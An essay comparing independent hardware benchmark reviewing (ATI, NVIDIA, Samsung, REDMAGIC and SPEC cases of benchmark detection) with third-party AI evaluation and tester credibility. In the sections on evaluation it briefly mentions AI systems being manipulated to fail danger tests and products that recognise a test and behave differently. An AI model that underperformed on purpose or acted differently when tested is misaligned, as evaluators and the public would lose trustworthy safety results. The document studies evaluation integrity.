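# What independent hardware reviewing teaches about credible third-party AI evaluation

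## Who tests hardware and AI models, and what makes a tester credible?

Independent hardware reviewers have no part in making the computer parts and devices they test, such as processors, graphics cards and phones, and they write for readers who may want to buy one. Third-party AI evaluation is a similar but younger practice in which outsiders test an AI model and report what it can do, or how much harm it could help someone cause. Hardware reviewers have about three decades of experience with benchmark tricks, while the UK government's AI testing institute, one of the larger outside testers, has operated only since November 2023.

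Readers of hardware reviews and AI evaluations rely on numbers they mostly can't check, and the company being tested cares a great deal about the results. In 2001, for example, reviewers found that the driver for an ATI graphics card lowered image quality to gain speed specifically in Quake III, a game they used as a speed test.

### Benchmarks and the people who write them

A vendor is the company that makes the hardware under test, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. Reviewers compare vendors' products by running a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The workload is the work those tasks make the product do, such as drawing a scene or solving a set of problems.

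SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, is a non-profit founded in 1988 that writes benchmarks for processors and servers, among other things. It says a useful benchmark should give similar results when run again, work on many kinds of system, and come with run rules that specify what tuning the tester may do. The benchmark should also check the answers, because a program that hits an error can finish in half the time because it skipped half the work.

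For each program in SPEC's 2026 processor speed suites, the score is the time a fixed reference machine took divided by the time the tested system took. The reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays Othello, so a system that finishes it in about 2,956 seconds scores 12.70. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* ratios. The choice of reference machine therefore doesn't affect the ratio between two systems' overall scores. A vendor can, however, raise the overall score by working on a single program. The integer speed suite has thirteen programs, and doubling the score on one raises the overall score by about 5.5%, even if the other twelve run no faster.

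Benchmark makers are companies or consortia that write benchmarks and set the rules for using them. Examples are SPEC and Futuremark, which is now part of the testing company UL Solutions. A benchmark maker can have vendors among its members. SPEC does, and according to Tom's Hardware its committee includes people from Intel, AMD, IBM, Arm and Nvidia. SPEC (2026) describes its latest processor suites as the result of several years' work by competing organisations. Rivalry between members helps guard against bias. Tom's Hardware reports that SPEC left out two media compression formats, AV1 and Opus, to head off claims of bias based on who sits on the committee.

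Review outlets, which include magazines, websites and video channels, run published benchmarks, usually alongside their own tests, and write up the results for people deciding what to buy. The vendor often supplies the product as a review sample, a unit lent or given to the reviewer, usually before launch. The sample commonly comes with an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a date the vendor sets. A reviewer who would rather not depend on the vendor can wait and buy a retail unit from an ordinary shop, but then the review comes out late.

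### Why a score is worth influencing

According to the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust complaint against Intel (FTC, 2009), consumers use benchmark results to decide what to buy, computer makers use them to choose components, and processor makers use them to set prices and even model numbers. The complaint also cites an Intel paper, written to help governments draft specifications for buying computers, that recommended a particular benchmark for notebooks. A purchasing office that followed this recommendation would have required sellers to meet a benchmark score.

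These were allegations, and Intel settled. The complaint doesn't estimate how many sales a few extra benchmark points bring in. Intel's sales material is better evidence of the motive, because in 2008 it advertised the company's processors as 27% faster than the competition on one productivity benchmark. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010), which explains the settlement, lists lost trust in benchmarks among the harms to consumers, who need them to choose well. This harm could extend to buyers who never used an Intel chip.

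The company that builds an AI model is called its developer. The model's scores appear on leaderboards, which are public rankings that someone maintains. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distinguishes two main kinds. Static leaderboards rank models on a fixed set of test questions. Arena leaderboards show people outputs from different models and rank the models by which outputs people prefer.

A business choosing a model may well start from such a ranking and read too much into it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that every score contains some luck and the top score probably contains more than most, so it overstates the performance the buyer will get. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the top score rose thirteen times during 2025. Seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated overstatement in the current leaders' scores, so they were too small to support a claim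 to be the best.

Even a small lead can be valuable to a developer. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) assumes that a developer gains something for having the top model in a category and nothing for second place. Such a developer would enter a model that had no hope of winning overall if it could win a narrower category, such as models whose weights anyone can download. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) considers how the incentive to rank well affects an earlier decision about how to divide investment between different abilities. Both papers assume that ranking well is valuable. That is plausible, but a vendor's own advertisements are stronger evidence for it than the papers' assumption.

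One way to act on the motive is benchmark detection, in which a product recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. The classic check is a renamed-copy test, in which the reviewer runs the same workload under a name or form the product can't recognise and compares the two scores.

Another problem with testing AI models is contamination, which means that the text a model learned from included test questions or their answers. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text and benchmark questions circulate online. A held-out test guards against contamination by keeping the questions from the developer, so that no model can train on them. The US standards agency NIST runs a similar programme that scores models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Testers can also regularly replace some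 of the tests in a suite, which is called workload rotation, to try to make tuning for known tests a waste of effort.

### The outsiders who test AI

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models and is neither their developer nor under the developer's control. Different kinds of organisation fit this definition.

Of the AI testers, Epoch AI is the closest to a hardware review site. It runs benchmarks on the leading models under consistent settings, collects results from elsewhere, and publishes everything in a public database. Its funding is mostly philanthropic. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of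 dangerous biology and how well their safeguards work. In several cases it has done this before a model's release.

Some testers are commercial. Scale AI announced an agreement with the US government's institute that lets developers of any size have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. A hardware vendor would welcome similar control over who sees a reviewer's results.

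One government institute is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the institute's priorities as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards.

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows a White House campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", described in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). The institute published its evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 under the name CAISI.

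The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* include making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for national security risks. They also include representing US interests against burdensome foreign regulation and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. So although the institute is independent of any one developer, it is not neutral between an American model and a Chinese one.

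### Method, access and money

A tester's credibility depends on a method that resists gaming and that others can check, access that the tested company cannot use as leverage, and income that is not tied to the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends much the same under the headings of rigour, access and independence. Several of its authors work for evaluators, which stand to gain if developers commission more outside assessments. One works for UL Solutions, the owner of Futuremark.

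Testing methods can change scores even when nobody cheats. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI ran the same test sixteen times and averaged 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but says the exact cause is hard to find because testers often don't publish their prompts. For hardware, GfxSpeak's *Lies, damned lies, and benchmarks* quotes Cunniff's rule of thumb that runs of a good benchmark may vary by up to 5%.

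Publishing everything would settle many such disputes. Hardware reviewers can usually do this, but AI evaluators sometimes shouldn't. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, asks evaluators to document methods, configurations and uncertainty, but to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. For example, publishing a set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous could do both.

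Access is the condition that a company can most easily use to pressure testers. A company that gives a tester pre-release access to a product or model can refuse it next time. In AI, access can also include the model's internals and the company's records, which no tester can buy in a shop. Developers usually grant this deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, sees outside assessments as useful for confirming safety claims and adding expertise "where appropriate", but the developer decides where they are appropriate unless the law requires otherwise.

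A tester can meet one condition without meeting the others. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but those companies give it access and large amounts of free model use. A reviewer who buys every graphics card at retail doesn't depend on manufacturers for access, but may still sell them advertising.

### Ranking products and judging danger

AI evaluators rank models for people who want to use them, and they judge whether models are dangerous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, mentions both jobs in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its reasons for running an evaluation include comparing the capabilities of different models and assessing how far someone could misuse a model for cyber attacks. Hardware reviewing is much more like ranking, so applying its lessons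 to judgments about danger requires some care.

A fair comparison usually requires the same conditions for everything tested, but finding the most a model can do requires searching for the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out its best. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that a tester who uses a prompt that suits a model badly learns little about what the model could do with a better one. UK AISI concedes that it is still a long way from being able to claim that its testing draws out as much capability as a determined attacker might.

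Hardware vendors always want higher scores. AI developers want them on coding leaderboards, but are tempted to look weak on weapons tests, where a high score may mean delay, extra safeguards and bad press. For example, a developer would not want to advertise SecureBio's finding that a pre-release model outscored every other model SecureBio had tested on the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the four sets of biology questions it used. UK AISI has already raised the concern that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular tests.

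Mistakes also differ in the harm they cause. Someone who trusts an inflated graphics score ends up with a slower card than they paid for. If an evaluator misses a model's ability to help with a biological attack, the people harmed may never have used the model. UK AISI accordingly declines to treat its results as a certificate of safety, saying the science is too young.

The danger from AI also extends beyond the product. A processor review doesn't need to cover Intel's office security, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine AI companies' information security, how they make safety decisions, and the unreleased models their staff use internally. Much of that evidence is private, which complicates the side-by-side comparisons that hardware readers take for granted. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that easy comparison between companies helps press them to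 behave better. But if the aim is to inform people about the overall level of risk, and the assessor needs the companies' secrets to do it, comparison may backfire, because it gives each company more to lose by sharing them.

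## How did hardware vendors game benchmarks, and how were they caught?

A program uses a graphics card by sending drawing requests to a driver, the software that the card's vendor writes to turn those requests into instructions for the card. The driver handles every request a benchmark makes and can look up which program made it. A vendor can therefore get a better score by changing the driver, without building a better card.

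### Recognising a program by its name

The crudest way for a driver to detect a benchmark is to check its file name. Raymond Chen (2004), in *Defrauding the WHQL driver certification process*, recalls a driver that ran a Microsoft demonstration program called 3D Tunnel extremely fast. When the file was renamed from TUNNEL.EXE to FUNNEL.EXE, the program ran slowly again. Renaming a file doesn't change its code, so the driver had to be checking the name.

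Chen, who has worked on Windows for over thirty years, also describes a driver that exploited how benchmarks often measured text speed, which was by having the card draw the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog. When the text exactly matched that sentence, the driver drew nothing three times out of four, so the benchmark recorded four times the speed. *What were the tests that WinG did to evaluate video cards?* (2012) attributes the story to a colleague of Chen's who was writing video card benchmarks in about 1995. Chen names no vendor, and this is one developer's memory of another's anecdote. Still, the trick would only work on a benchmark that didn't check whether the text appeared on the screen.

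In October 2001 the enthusiast website HardOCP caught ATI gaming Quake III benchmarks. HardOCP used a small program called quackifier to change every "Quake" in the game's program file to "Quack". ATI's Radeon 8500 ran the altered game about 15% slower on the same computer, with the same operating system and driver, according to Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?* (2001).

Slashdot readers raised some good objections, including that the editing itself might have slowed the game down. Another reader replied by quoting the end of HardOCP's article, where HardOCP reported running the same tests with NVIDIA's drivers and seeing no such effect. If the editing had damaged the game, NVIDIA's card should have slowed down too.

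It was harder to rule out that ATI was simply serving its customers, many of whom played Quake III. ATI's public relations director said roughly this, explaining that it tuned its drivers for particular popular games as well as for game engines and operating systems. A 15% gap shows that the driver recognised the game, but not whether players were better or worse off as a result.

People had to look at the rendered pictures to see what ATI's driver was doing. When it recognised Quake III, it lowered the quality of the textures, which are the images that cover walls, floors and characters. The card then had less data to move and could draw more frames per second. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* attributed this to heavier compression, while some Slashdot readers, going by a German site's screenshots, thought the driver was using fewer colours and less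 detailed versions of the textures. Either way, a reviewer who set both cards to maximum detail was comparing NVIDIA's speed at that setting with ATI's speed at reduced texture quality. Weinand's *RADEON 8500* review for Tom's Hardware later greyed out the old driver's Quake III scores because they weren't directly comparable with the new driver's.

The Register thought the fuss was overdone. It argued that you had to enlarge the picture to four times its normal size to really see the difference, and that the driver is part of what a customer buys. These are fair points about playing the game, but they are a weaker defence of the benchmark score, because ATI had told nobody it was trading image quality for speed until HardOCP exposed it. ATI also turned out not to need the trade. By mid-November a new driver had brought the Radeon's image quality up to that of NVIDIA's GeForce3, and *ATI's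 Radeon 8500* (Shimpi, 2001) found the two cards' speeds within 4% of each other. ATI said its tuning now worked in every game built on the Quake III engine.

Screenshots can't expose a cheat that leaves the picture unchanged. Some years later, the review site Tech Report found that the driver for Intel's built-in graphics changed its behaviour when it detected the file name of the benchmark 3DMark Vantage. According to TechPowerUp's summary, the driver raised the score by passing some of the graphics work to the computer's main processor, which didn't affect the picture. Tech Report caught this by logging how busy the processor was during the graphics tests, and the logs differed starkly between runs with the original file name and a changed one. It also tested Crysis Warhead, a real game on the driver's detection list, under its own name and then as Crisis.exe.

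### Recognising the contents of the test

A driver that checks only file names is easy to fool. In 2003 NVIDIA's drivers were looking inside the test.

The test was 3DMark03, which Futuremark had built from four short scenes that imitate games. The website ExtremeTech noticed that its 3DMark03 results disagreed with its results from eight real games. It first blamed shaders, which the benchmark used but seven of the eight games didn't. Shaders are small programs that run on the graphics card and work out where the points of an object go or what colour each pixel should be. But the excerpt of ExtremeTech's article in Neowin's *nvidia caught cheating again* then gives another explanation, that NVIDIA's driver was doing less work than the benchmark required.

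Meanwhile, members of Futuremark's beta programme had noticed that parts of 3DMark03's scenes looked wrong on NVIDIA's cards when the camera left its usual path. Members paid a fee for a developer's version of the benchmark, which was identical to the public one except for some extra tools. In the public version the camera follows the same path in every run, but one of the extra tools lets users steer it anywhere while the test is running.

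Futuremark's *Audit Report* (2003), published on 23 May, identified eight detection mechanisms in NVIDIA's drivers. The following three are the easiest to picture.

The first involves the back buffer, the memory where the card assembles the next frame while the screen shows the current one. A program normally tells the card to wipe this memory before each new frame. If the new frame will cover every pixel, skipping the wipe saves time without changing the picture. If part of the frame stays empty, as in a view of outer space, the old picture shows through and the stars smear. NVIDIA's driver recognised a shader in the second game scene and then applied its own rules for when to wipe. It wiped only at the moments when the standard camera would show outer space. Someone who used the free camera to stay outside the spaceship for the whole test could therefore see the smearing switch on and off.

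In the fourth scene, the driver also added clip planes, which are invisible boundaries beyond which the card draws nothing. NVIDIA placed them to cut off the sky just outside the standard camera's view, so the card had less sky to draw and the public test looked perfect. With the free camera, a user could turn and see the sky end abruptly. I find it hard to imagine a use for this outside the benchmark, because players can look wherever they like in a game.

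The driver also replaced whole shaders. In the fourth scene, a demanding pixel shader renders the surface of a lake. The driver recognised that shader and, as far as Futuremark could tell, replaced it with a less demanding one of NVIDIA's own. On some systems, this more than doubled the frame rate early in the scene. Futuremark compared the water with the output of other cards and of the DirectX reference rasteriser, a program that produces the correct image, and found it similar but not identical.

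To confirm that the driver was recognising these shaders, Futuremark had to disguise them without changing what they did. In most cases it only had to swap two registers, the small slots that hold numbers during a calculation. If a shader keeps a colour in slot 1 and a brightness in slot 2, it can keep them the other way round, as long as every later step uses the new slots. The card does the same sums and draws the same picture, but the shader's text is different, so a driver that looks for an exact match won't find one.

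A GeForce FX 5900 Ultra scored 5,806 points on the original test, build 320, and 4,679 on the disguised test, build 330. The score fell by 1,127 points, or 19.4%. Futuremark mistakenly called this a 24.1% drop, which is the loss divided by the new score instead of the old one. The 24.1% figure correctly measures how much the old score was inflated relative to the new one.

The total score of ATI's Radeon 9800 Pro fell 1.9% on the same system, which is within Futuremark's 3% margin of error and so was not evidence of cheating by itself. But almost all of that loss came from an 8.2% drop in the fourth scene, and Futuremark concluded that ATI's driver had detected that scene too.

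Futuremark's audit was limited because it couldn't read the source code of NVIDIA's driver. It could show that the driver reacted to a shader, but not always what the driver did next. For the sixth mechanism, Futuremark reported that blocking the detection lowered the frame rate and that it hadn't found out why. Still, the timing suggests intent, because as far as Futuremark knew, every driver with these mechanisms was released after 3DMark03.

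Futuremark also used the audit to defend benchmarks like its own, arguing that cheating is easier to hide in a real game because game makers have little reason to share their source code or help outsiders investigate. It had a commercial interest in saying so, and HardOCP had caught ATI in a real game without any such help. But the free camera did matter in the audit, because the missing sky would otherwise have stayed out of view.

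Within about a week of build 330, Futuremark had agreed to a joint statement with NVIDIA that called the driver's behaviour optimisation rather than cheating. Slashdot's *More 'Application-Specific' Optimizations in NVidia Drivers* (2003) reports that Tech Report then found further changes to image quality in Futuremark's latest build, and that the changes disappeared when Tech Report renamed the program file.

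### Lifting the limits on power and heat

Phone makers found a way to raise benchmark scores without skipping any work or degrading the images. A phone's chip can usually run faster than it does in everyday use, but this produces more heat and drains the battery sooner, so the phone's software keeps adjusting the speed. If the software relaxes its limits whenever a benchmark starts, the phone really does run faster, but only during the benchmark.

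In 2013 a member of the Beyond3D forum called AndreiF alleged that the graphics processor in one version of Samsung's Galaxy S 4 ran at 533 MHz in certain benchmarks and at no more than 480 MHz in everything else. Klug and Shimpi (2013), in *Looking at CPU/GPU Benchmark Optimizations in Galaxy S 4*, checked the claim for the review site AnandTech. They used a simple command to check the phone's graphics speed repeatedly while they ran different programs. The processor ran at 480 MHz in even the most demanding games, but at 532 MHz in the benchmarks AnTuTu, Quadrant and GLBenchmark 2.5.1.

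They also had something close to a ready-made renamed copy of GLBenchmark in GFXBench 2.7, a newer version whose makers confirmed that the low-level tests in the two were identical. The phone didn't give the newer version special treatment. Over five runs of a test that counts how many triangles the phone can draw, it averaged 43.2 million a second on the old version and 37.9 million on the new one, a difference of about 14%. The slowest run on the old version was well ahead of the fastest run on the new one, so the difference wasn't noise.

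Klug and Shimpi then opened the file of the app that controlled the phone's speed and found the word "BenchmarkBooster" and the names of several benchmarks. The list included the free version of a test called Linpack but not the paid one. It also left out GLBenchmark 2.5.1, which the phone plainly boosted, so anyone who read only the list would have missed that test.

The phone also pushed its main processor to a high speed as soon as one of the chosen benchmarks opened and kept it there, even while the benchmark sat idle at its menu. Ordinary apps could reach the same processor speeds when they needed them, but they could never get the 532 MHz graphics speed.

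By October the two reviewers suspected many more devices. *They're (Almost) All Dirty* (Shimpi and Klug, 2013) tabulates which of seven benchmarks made each of thirteen devices jump to its top processor speed. Eight devices did so for at least one benchmark, and all eight did so for AnTuTu. Samsung's Galaxy Note 3 did so for six of the seven. The five devices that did so for none were two from Motorola, two from Google's Nexus line and NVIDIA's Shield.

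The table also helps show who was responsible. The HTC One and the Nexus 7 both used Qualcomm's Snapdragon 600 chip, but only the HTC One reacted to benchmarks. That points to the phone makers rather than Qualcomm, as Shimpi and Klug also concluded.

The gains were small. On the Note 3, a graphics benchmark called Basemark X ran 3.3% faster under its own name than under a false one when drawing to the screen, and 10% faster when drawing off-screen. The reviewers expected about 3% from the processor trick and couldn't explain the 10%. A processor test, AndEBench, gained 4.4%. Shimpi and Klug argued that even a few per cent could give the marketing department a win, because rival phones often contained the same chip.

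The gain was much larger in 2026. In March the Japanese-language YouTube channel Saityo showed that the REDMAGIC 11 Pro, a gaming phone, scored much higher on a standard benchmark app than on a disguised version, as Android Authority reported. UL Solutions, which now owns 3DMark, obtained the phones and compared their scores on the public 3DMark app and on a private, renamed copy that neither the public nor manufacturers can get. Both apps ran identical tests, but scores on the public app were up to 24% higher, according to the company's *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026).

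The REDMAGIC 11 Pro seemed to switch itself into something like its high-power "Diablo" mode, and UL Solutions found no way to prevent this in 3DMark. Parts of the phone's surface went above 50°C. In some tests the phone got so hot that it shut down before finishing, according to Android Authority's *Nubia defends the ethics of REDMAGIC 11 Pro benchmark manipulation* (2026). Nubia replies in the article that owners can turn on the same performance themselves.

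### What a renamed copy can and can't show

How much a renamed-copy test proves depends on how carefully the tester runs it.

The workload has to be the same in both versions. UL Solutions could be sure of this because it owned the benchmark. Shimpi and Klug could be less sure with AndEBench, where they ran the old version's workload inside a newer version of the app. They acknowledged that part of the 4.4% came from differences in how the two versions were compiled from source code into a program the phone can run.

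Reviewers use competing products as controls. If a rival's card slows down by the same amount, the disguise itself probably caused the slowdown. Reviewers need to check the controls too, as ATI's 8.2% loss in a single scene shows.

The tester should also state a margin of error. Futuremark's was 3%, and a gap of 19% is far outside it. AnandTech's figures of 3.3% and 4.4% would be weak evidence on their own, since both fall within the 5% that GfxSpeak's rule of thumb allows between runs. They are believable because the reviewers had also seen the processor's speed jump.

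The table shows each result both ways, since reports switch between the two measures.

| Product and test | Recognised | Disguised | Excess over disguised score | Drop from recognised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATI Radeon 8500, Quake III | – | – | about 18% | about 15% |
| NVIDIA GeForce FX 5900 Ultra, 3DMark03 | 5,806 | 4,679 | 24.1% | 19.4% |
| Galaxy Note 3, AndEBench | 16,802 | 16,093 | 4.4% | 4.2% |
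| Galaxy Note 3, Basemark X on-screen | 16.036 | 15.525 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Galaxy Note 3, Basemark X off-screen | 13.528 | 12.294 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones, 3DMark | – | – | up to 24% | up to 19% |

A speed difference between a program and its renamed copy doesn't always mean that the vendor is inflating a score. Klug and Shimpi mention FurMark, a program that makes a graphics card draw as much power as possible. Graphics vendors slowed their cards when they detected FurMark, partly to prevent damage, so a renamed copy would have run faster than the original.

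Matching scores on the original and disguised tests are harder to interpret, because a product can recognise a test in several ways and a disguise may not hide all of them. Changing the file name of 3DMark03 would not have hidden its shaders from a driver that used them to detect the test. After Futuremark changed the shaders, Tech Report still found tricks that depended on the file name.

A bigger problem is tuning that responds to the type of work. Suppose a phone lifts its heat limits whenever a program draws a heavy 3D scene for a minute and nobody touches the screen. Benchmarks run this way, but hardly any real games do. The phone would speed up for both the original benchmark and the renamed copy, so their scores would match. Shimpi and Klug expected phone makers to move from recognising apps by name to recognising code or behaviour. To catch this, a tester needs a different workload,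 such as the real games that first made ExtremeTech suspicious. That evidence is weaker, because scores on different workloads can differ for reasons other than cheating.

Renaming also can't help if the tester and the customer have different software. Chen describes vendors who cheated WHQL, Microsoft's certification programme for drivers, in this way. The driver contained risky speed tricks that stayed off unless a hidden setting outside the driver turned them on. The vendor submitted the driver with the setting off, got it certified, and then shipped it with an installer that turned the setting on. The driver didn't need to recognise Microsoft's tests, so disguising them wouldn't have exposed the cheating. Microsoft would have had to test what customers were installing.

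### Who noticed, and what happened next

In each of the main cases, outsiders were the first to notice something odd: an enthusiast website in 2001, beta programme members and technology websites in 2003, a forum member in 2013 and a YouTuber in 2026. They had both the product and the test, and could run the test without anyone's permission. Benchmark makers and professional reviewers were better at working out the cause. In 2013, for example, the forum member AndreiF spotted the two graphics speeds, and AnandTech then found the app that controlled them.

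Getting caught didn't reliably make vendors stop. ATI removed its Quake III trick within weeks. But after AnandTech's July 2013 article, Samsung's Note 3 boosted 3DMark and Geekbench 3, which the Galaxy S 4 had not targeted. AnandTech had also been talking to phone and chip makers privately. When a reader suggested naming and shaming the companies, Shimpi replied that they had tried it in July and it "didn't work". AnandTech started giving its benchmarks private names instead, so that simple checks for a benchmark's name would fail.

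REDMAGIC's next phone, the RedMagic 12 Pro, raised the same suspicion. In December 2026, Schmidt reported in *Viel Leistung mit fragwürdigen Methoden*, a review for the German site Notebookcheck, that the phone's results differed conspicuously between the press and public versions of 3DMark. Schmidt took this as a sign of deliberate benchmark tuning and marked the phone down, but it still scored 84%, which the site rates as "good".

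## Who decides what counts as cheating, and can they enforce it?

On 2 June 2003, ten days after publishing its audit, Futuremark withdrew its accusation that NVIDIA had cheated, but it kept the patch that stopped NVIDIA's driver from recognising 3DMark03.

### Futuremark's reversal

TweakPC's *Futuremark und NVIDIA* (2003) reproduces the two companies' joint statement in full. Futuremark said it had just held its first detailed talks with NVIDIA in six months, and it now considered the driver's design "an application specific optimization and not a cheat". It explained that graphics chips had come to differ so much that each had its own fastest way of doing the same work. Futuremark already compiled some of its processor tests separately for AMD and Intel chips, and it would consider doing something similar for graphics. NVIDIA said it normally worked with game developers to tune their games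 for its cards, and would have liked to do the same with 3DMark03. Both companies wanted the industry to agree on clear rules.

Futuremark still forbade any change to 3DMark03's workload and said this rule had obliged it to release the patch. It didn't say its measurements had been wrong. According to Neowin's *Futuremark backs down on Nvidia cheat claims*, NVIDIA's newest hardware scored 14 to 22% lower when ZDNet tested the patched version, though it still matched ATI's latest Radeon at higher image-quality settings. A reviewer who used the patched benchmark would get those lower scores whatever Futuremark called the driver's behaviour.

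NVIDIA did have a decent argument about shaders. The Register's *FutureMark* explains that ATI's best chip calculated with 24-bit numbers, while NVIDIA's could switch between 32-bit, 16-bit and 12-bit ones. Fewer bits mean less precision but usually more speed. A test that requires at least 24 bits therefore suits ATI's chip and forces NVIDIA's into its slowest mode. The article quotes the game programmer John Carmack, who wrote that no mode allowed an exact comparison of the two. However, this argument doesn't excuse the clip planes that cut off the sky, which only worked because NVIDIA knew where 3DMark03's camera would go.

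The Register also predicted problems if Futuremark wrote separate code for each vendor's chips. Futuremark would have to update the benchmark whenever a vendor found a new trick, which would make scores harder to compare. Any vendor whose latest improvement missed the deadline would complain of bias.

It isn't clear why Futuremark backed down. The Register guessed from the outcome that both companies' lawyers had won concessions, but it reported no lawsuit or threat of one. It also took comments by 3DMark's producer, Patric Ojala, as a tacit admission that Futuremark couldn't risk antagonising a company like NVIDIA.

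Money is a plausible reason. Chip makers helped fund 3DMark by paying to belong to Futuremark's beta programme. NVIDIA had quit the programme some months before the audit and rejoined in August. Futuremark (2003) then listed sixteen members, including AMD, ATI, Intel and three publications, one of which, ExtremeTech, had helped expose NVIDIA's driver. Futuremark's head of sales said that NVIDIA's membership "further validates our benchmark development model". Futuremark also sold a professional version of 3DMark03, at $19.95 for individuals and $250 for companies. It didn't announce what members paid, so outsiders couldn't tell how much NVIDIA's absence had cost it.

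### Telling tuning from cheating

In September, after several months of talks with hardware makers, Futuremark (2003) published four rules for graphics drivers:

1. A driver must not change the image quality that 3DMark asks for.
2. It must not detect 3DMark, directly or indirectly, unless Futuremark approves this as a way to fix a specific hardware error.
3. It must not contain optimisations that use data from 3DMark's own tests.
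4. It may contain general optimisations that benefit applications in general, as long as the picture is mathematically consistent with the output of the DirectX reference rasteriser.

In June, Futuremark cleared NVIDIA by calling its work an application-specific optimisation. In September, it banned all application-specific optimisations for 3DMark. The NVIDIA driver it had audited in May would have failed under the new rules, because all eight of the driver's mechanisms depended on detecting the test.

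The idea behind the rules is that a 3DMark score is only useful as a guide to how a card will run other programs. A driver update that draws all water faster speeds up games as well as the lake in 3DMark03, but an update that speeds up only that lake raises the score without making any game run faster. Futuremark accepted that tuning for a single game might be fine, since people buy graphics cards to play games.

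But vendors' game-by-game tuning is also a good argument against the rules. If NVIDIA's engineers hand-tune the twenty most popular games, people who play those games get the extra speed, so a benchmark that forbids such tuning will understate the card's performance for them. It will be a better guide for people who play obscure games that no engineer has tuned. A reviewer can test both popular and obscure games, but a single 3DMark score can't describe performance in both.

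Nubia, which makes the REDMAGIC phones, argued differently in 2026. It told Android Authority that its performance settings were a form of "transparency toward the hardware's true capabilities". The phone has a fan and liquid cooling, and owners can turn on Diablo mode for any demanding app. In Nubia's view, a benchmark should reflect what the hardware can achieve with those features on.

It is reasonable to want to know how well a gaming phone performs at full power, and UL Solutions' rules already allow reviewers to test this. A phone may use a high-performance mode during a test if the mode is off by default and the user turns it on. Nubia could have asked reviewers to turn on Diablo mode before running 3DMark. Instead, the phone raised its performance whenever it detected 3DMark. Nubia also said that users should decide how to balance power and heat, but its phone didn't give them that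 choice when they ran 3DMark.

### How SPEC's members check each other

SPEC has to draw the same line for compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. It supplies its benchmarks as source code, and whoever runs the test chooses the compiler. Intel makes its own. A better compiler raises the same processor's score, which SPEC accepts as long as the improvement also helps other programs.

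A suspiciously large gain doesn't always come from cheating. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* ran SPEC's 2026 suites with an older and a newer version of LLVM, a widely used compiler. With the newer version, a program that searches encrypted data ran 63% faster on an Intel system, 90% faster on an AMD one and 129% faster on an NVIDIA one. ServeTheHome couldn't tell which of LLVM's dozens of changes caused the gains, but it didn't suspect cheating.

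Even a generally useful optimisation can spoil a test. SPEC once included a program called matrix300 in its benchmark suite to exercise a computer's memory. By 1991 compilers could reorder the program's calculations so that it barely used the memory, so SPEC dropped it.

In February 2024, SPEC acted against an optimisation that it considered too narrow. In a note added to more than 2,000 results for Intel processors, it said that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into other formats such as web pages. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) quotes the note in full. The site later raised its count to more than 2,500, and Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* gives 2,600 in its headline.

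SPEC (2020) requires optimisations to improve performance for a wider class of programs than its own benchmark suites. In the same rule, SPEC concedes that it is sometimes hard to draw an exact line between legitimate optimisations and ones aimed only at the benchmark.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* shows roughly how much the trick raised scores. It compares an HPE server tested with the older Intel compiler and a Dell server tested with a newer one that lacked the optimisation. The Dell's processors had almost the same design as the HPE's but ran at higher clock speeds. As expected, the Dell was faster on nine of the ten programs, but it was markedly slower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome estimates that Intel's overall scores had been a single-digit percentage too high. That is consistent with how the overall score is calculated. It is a geometric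 mean, so making one of the ten programs run 50% faster raises it by about 4%.

SPEC's procedures allow it to replace every score on a page with "NC", for non-compliant, and put the reasons at the top (SPEC, 2024). In the Intel case it was less harsh: it left the scores visible, said it was keeping them for historical reference, and stopped publishing new results that used the optimisation. "Invalidates" is therefore too strong a word for what SPEC did.

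The notes also came late, after Intel had removed the optimisation from the compiler that most testers used for its next generation of server chips. Many appeared on results from companies like Dell and HPE, which had used Intel's compiler but hadn't written it.

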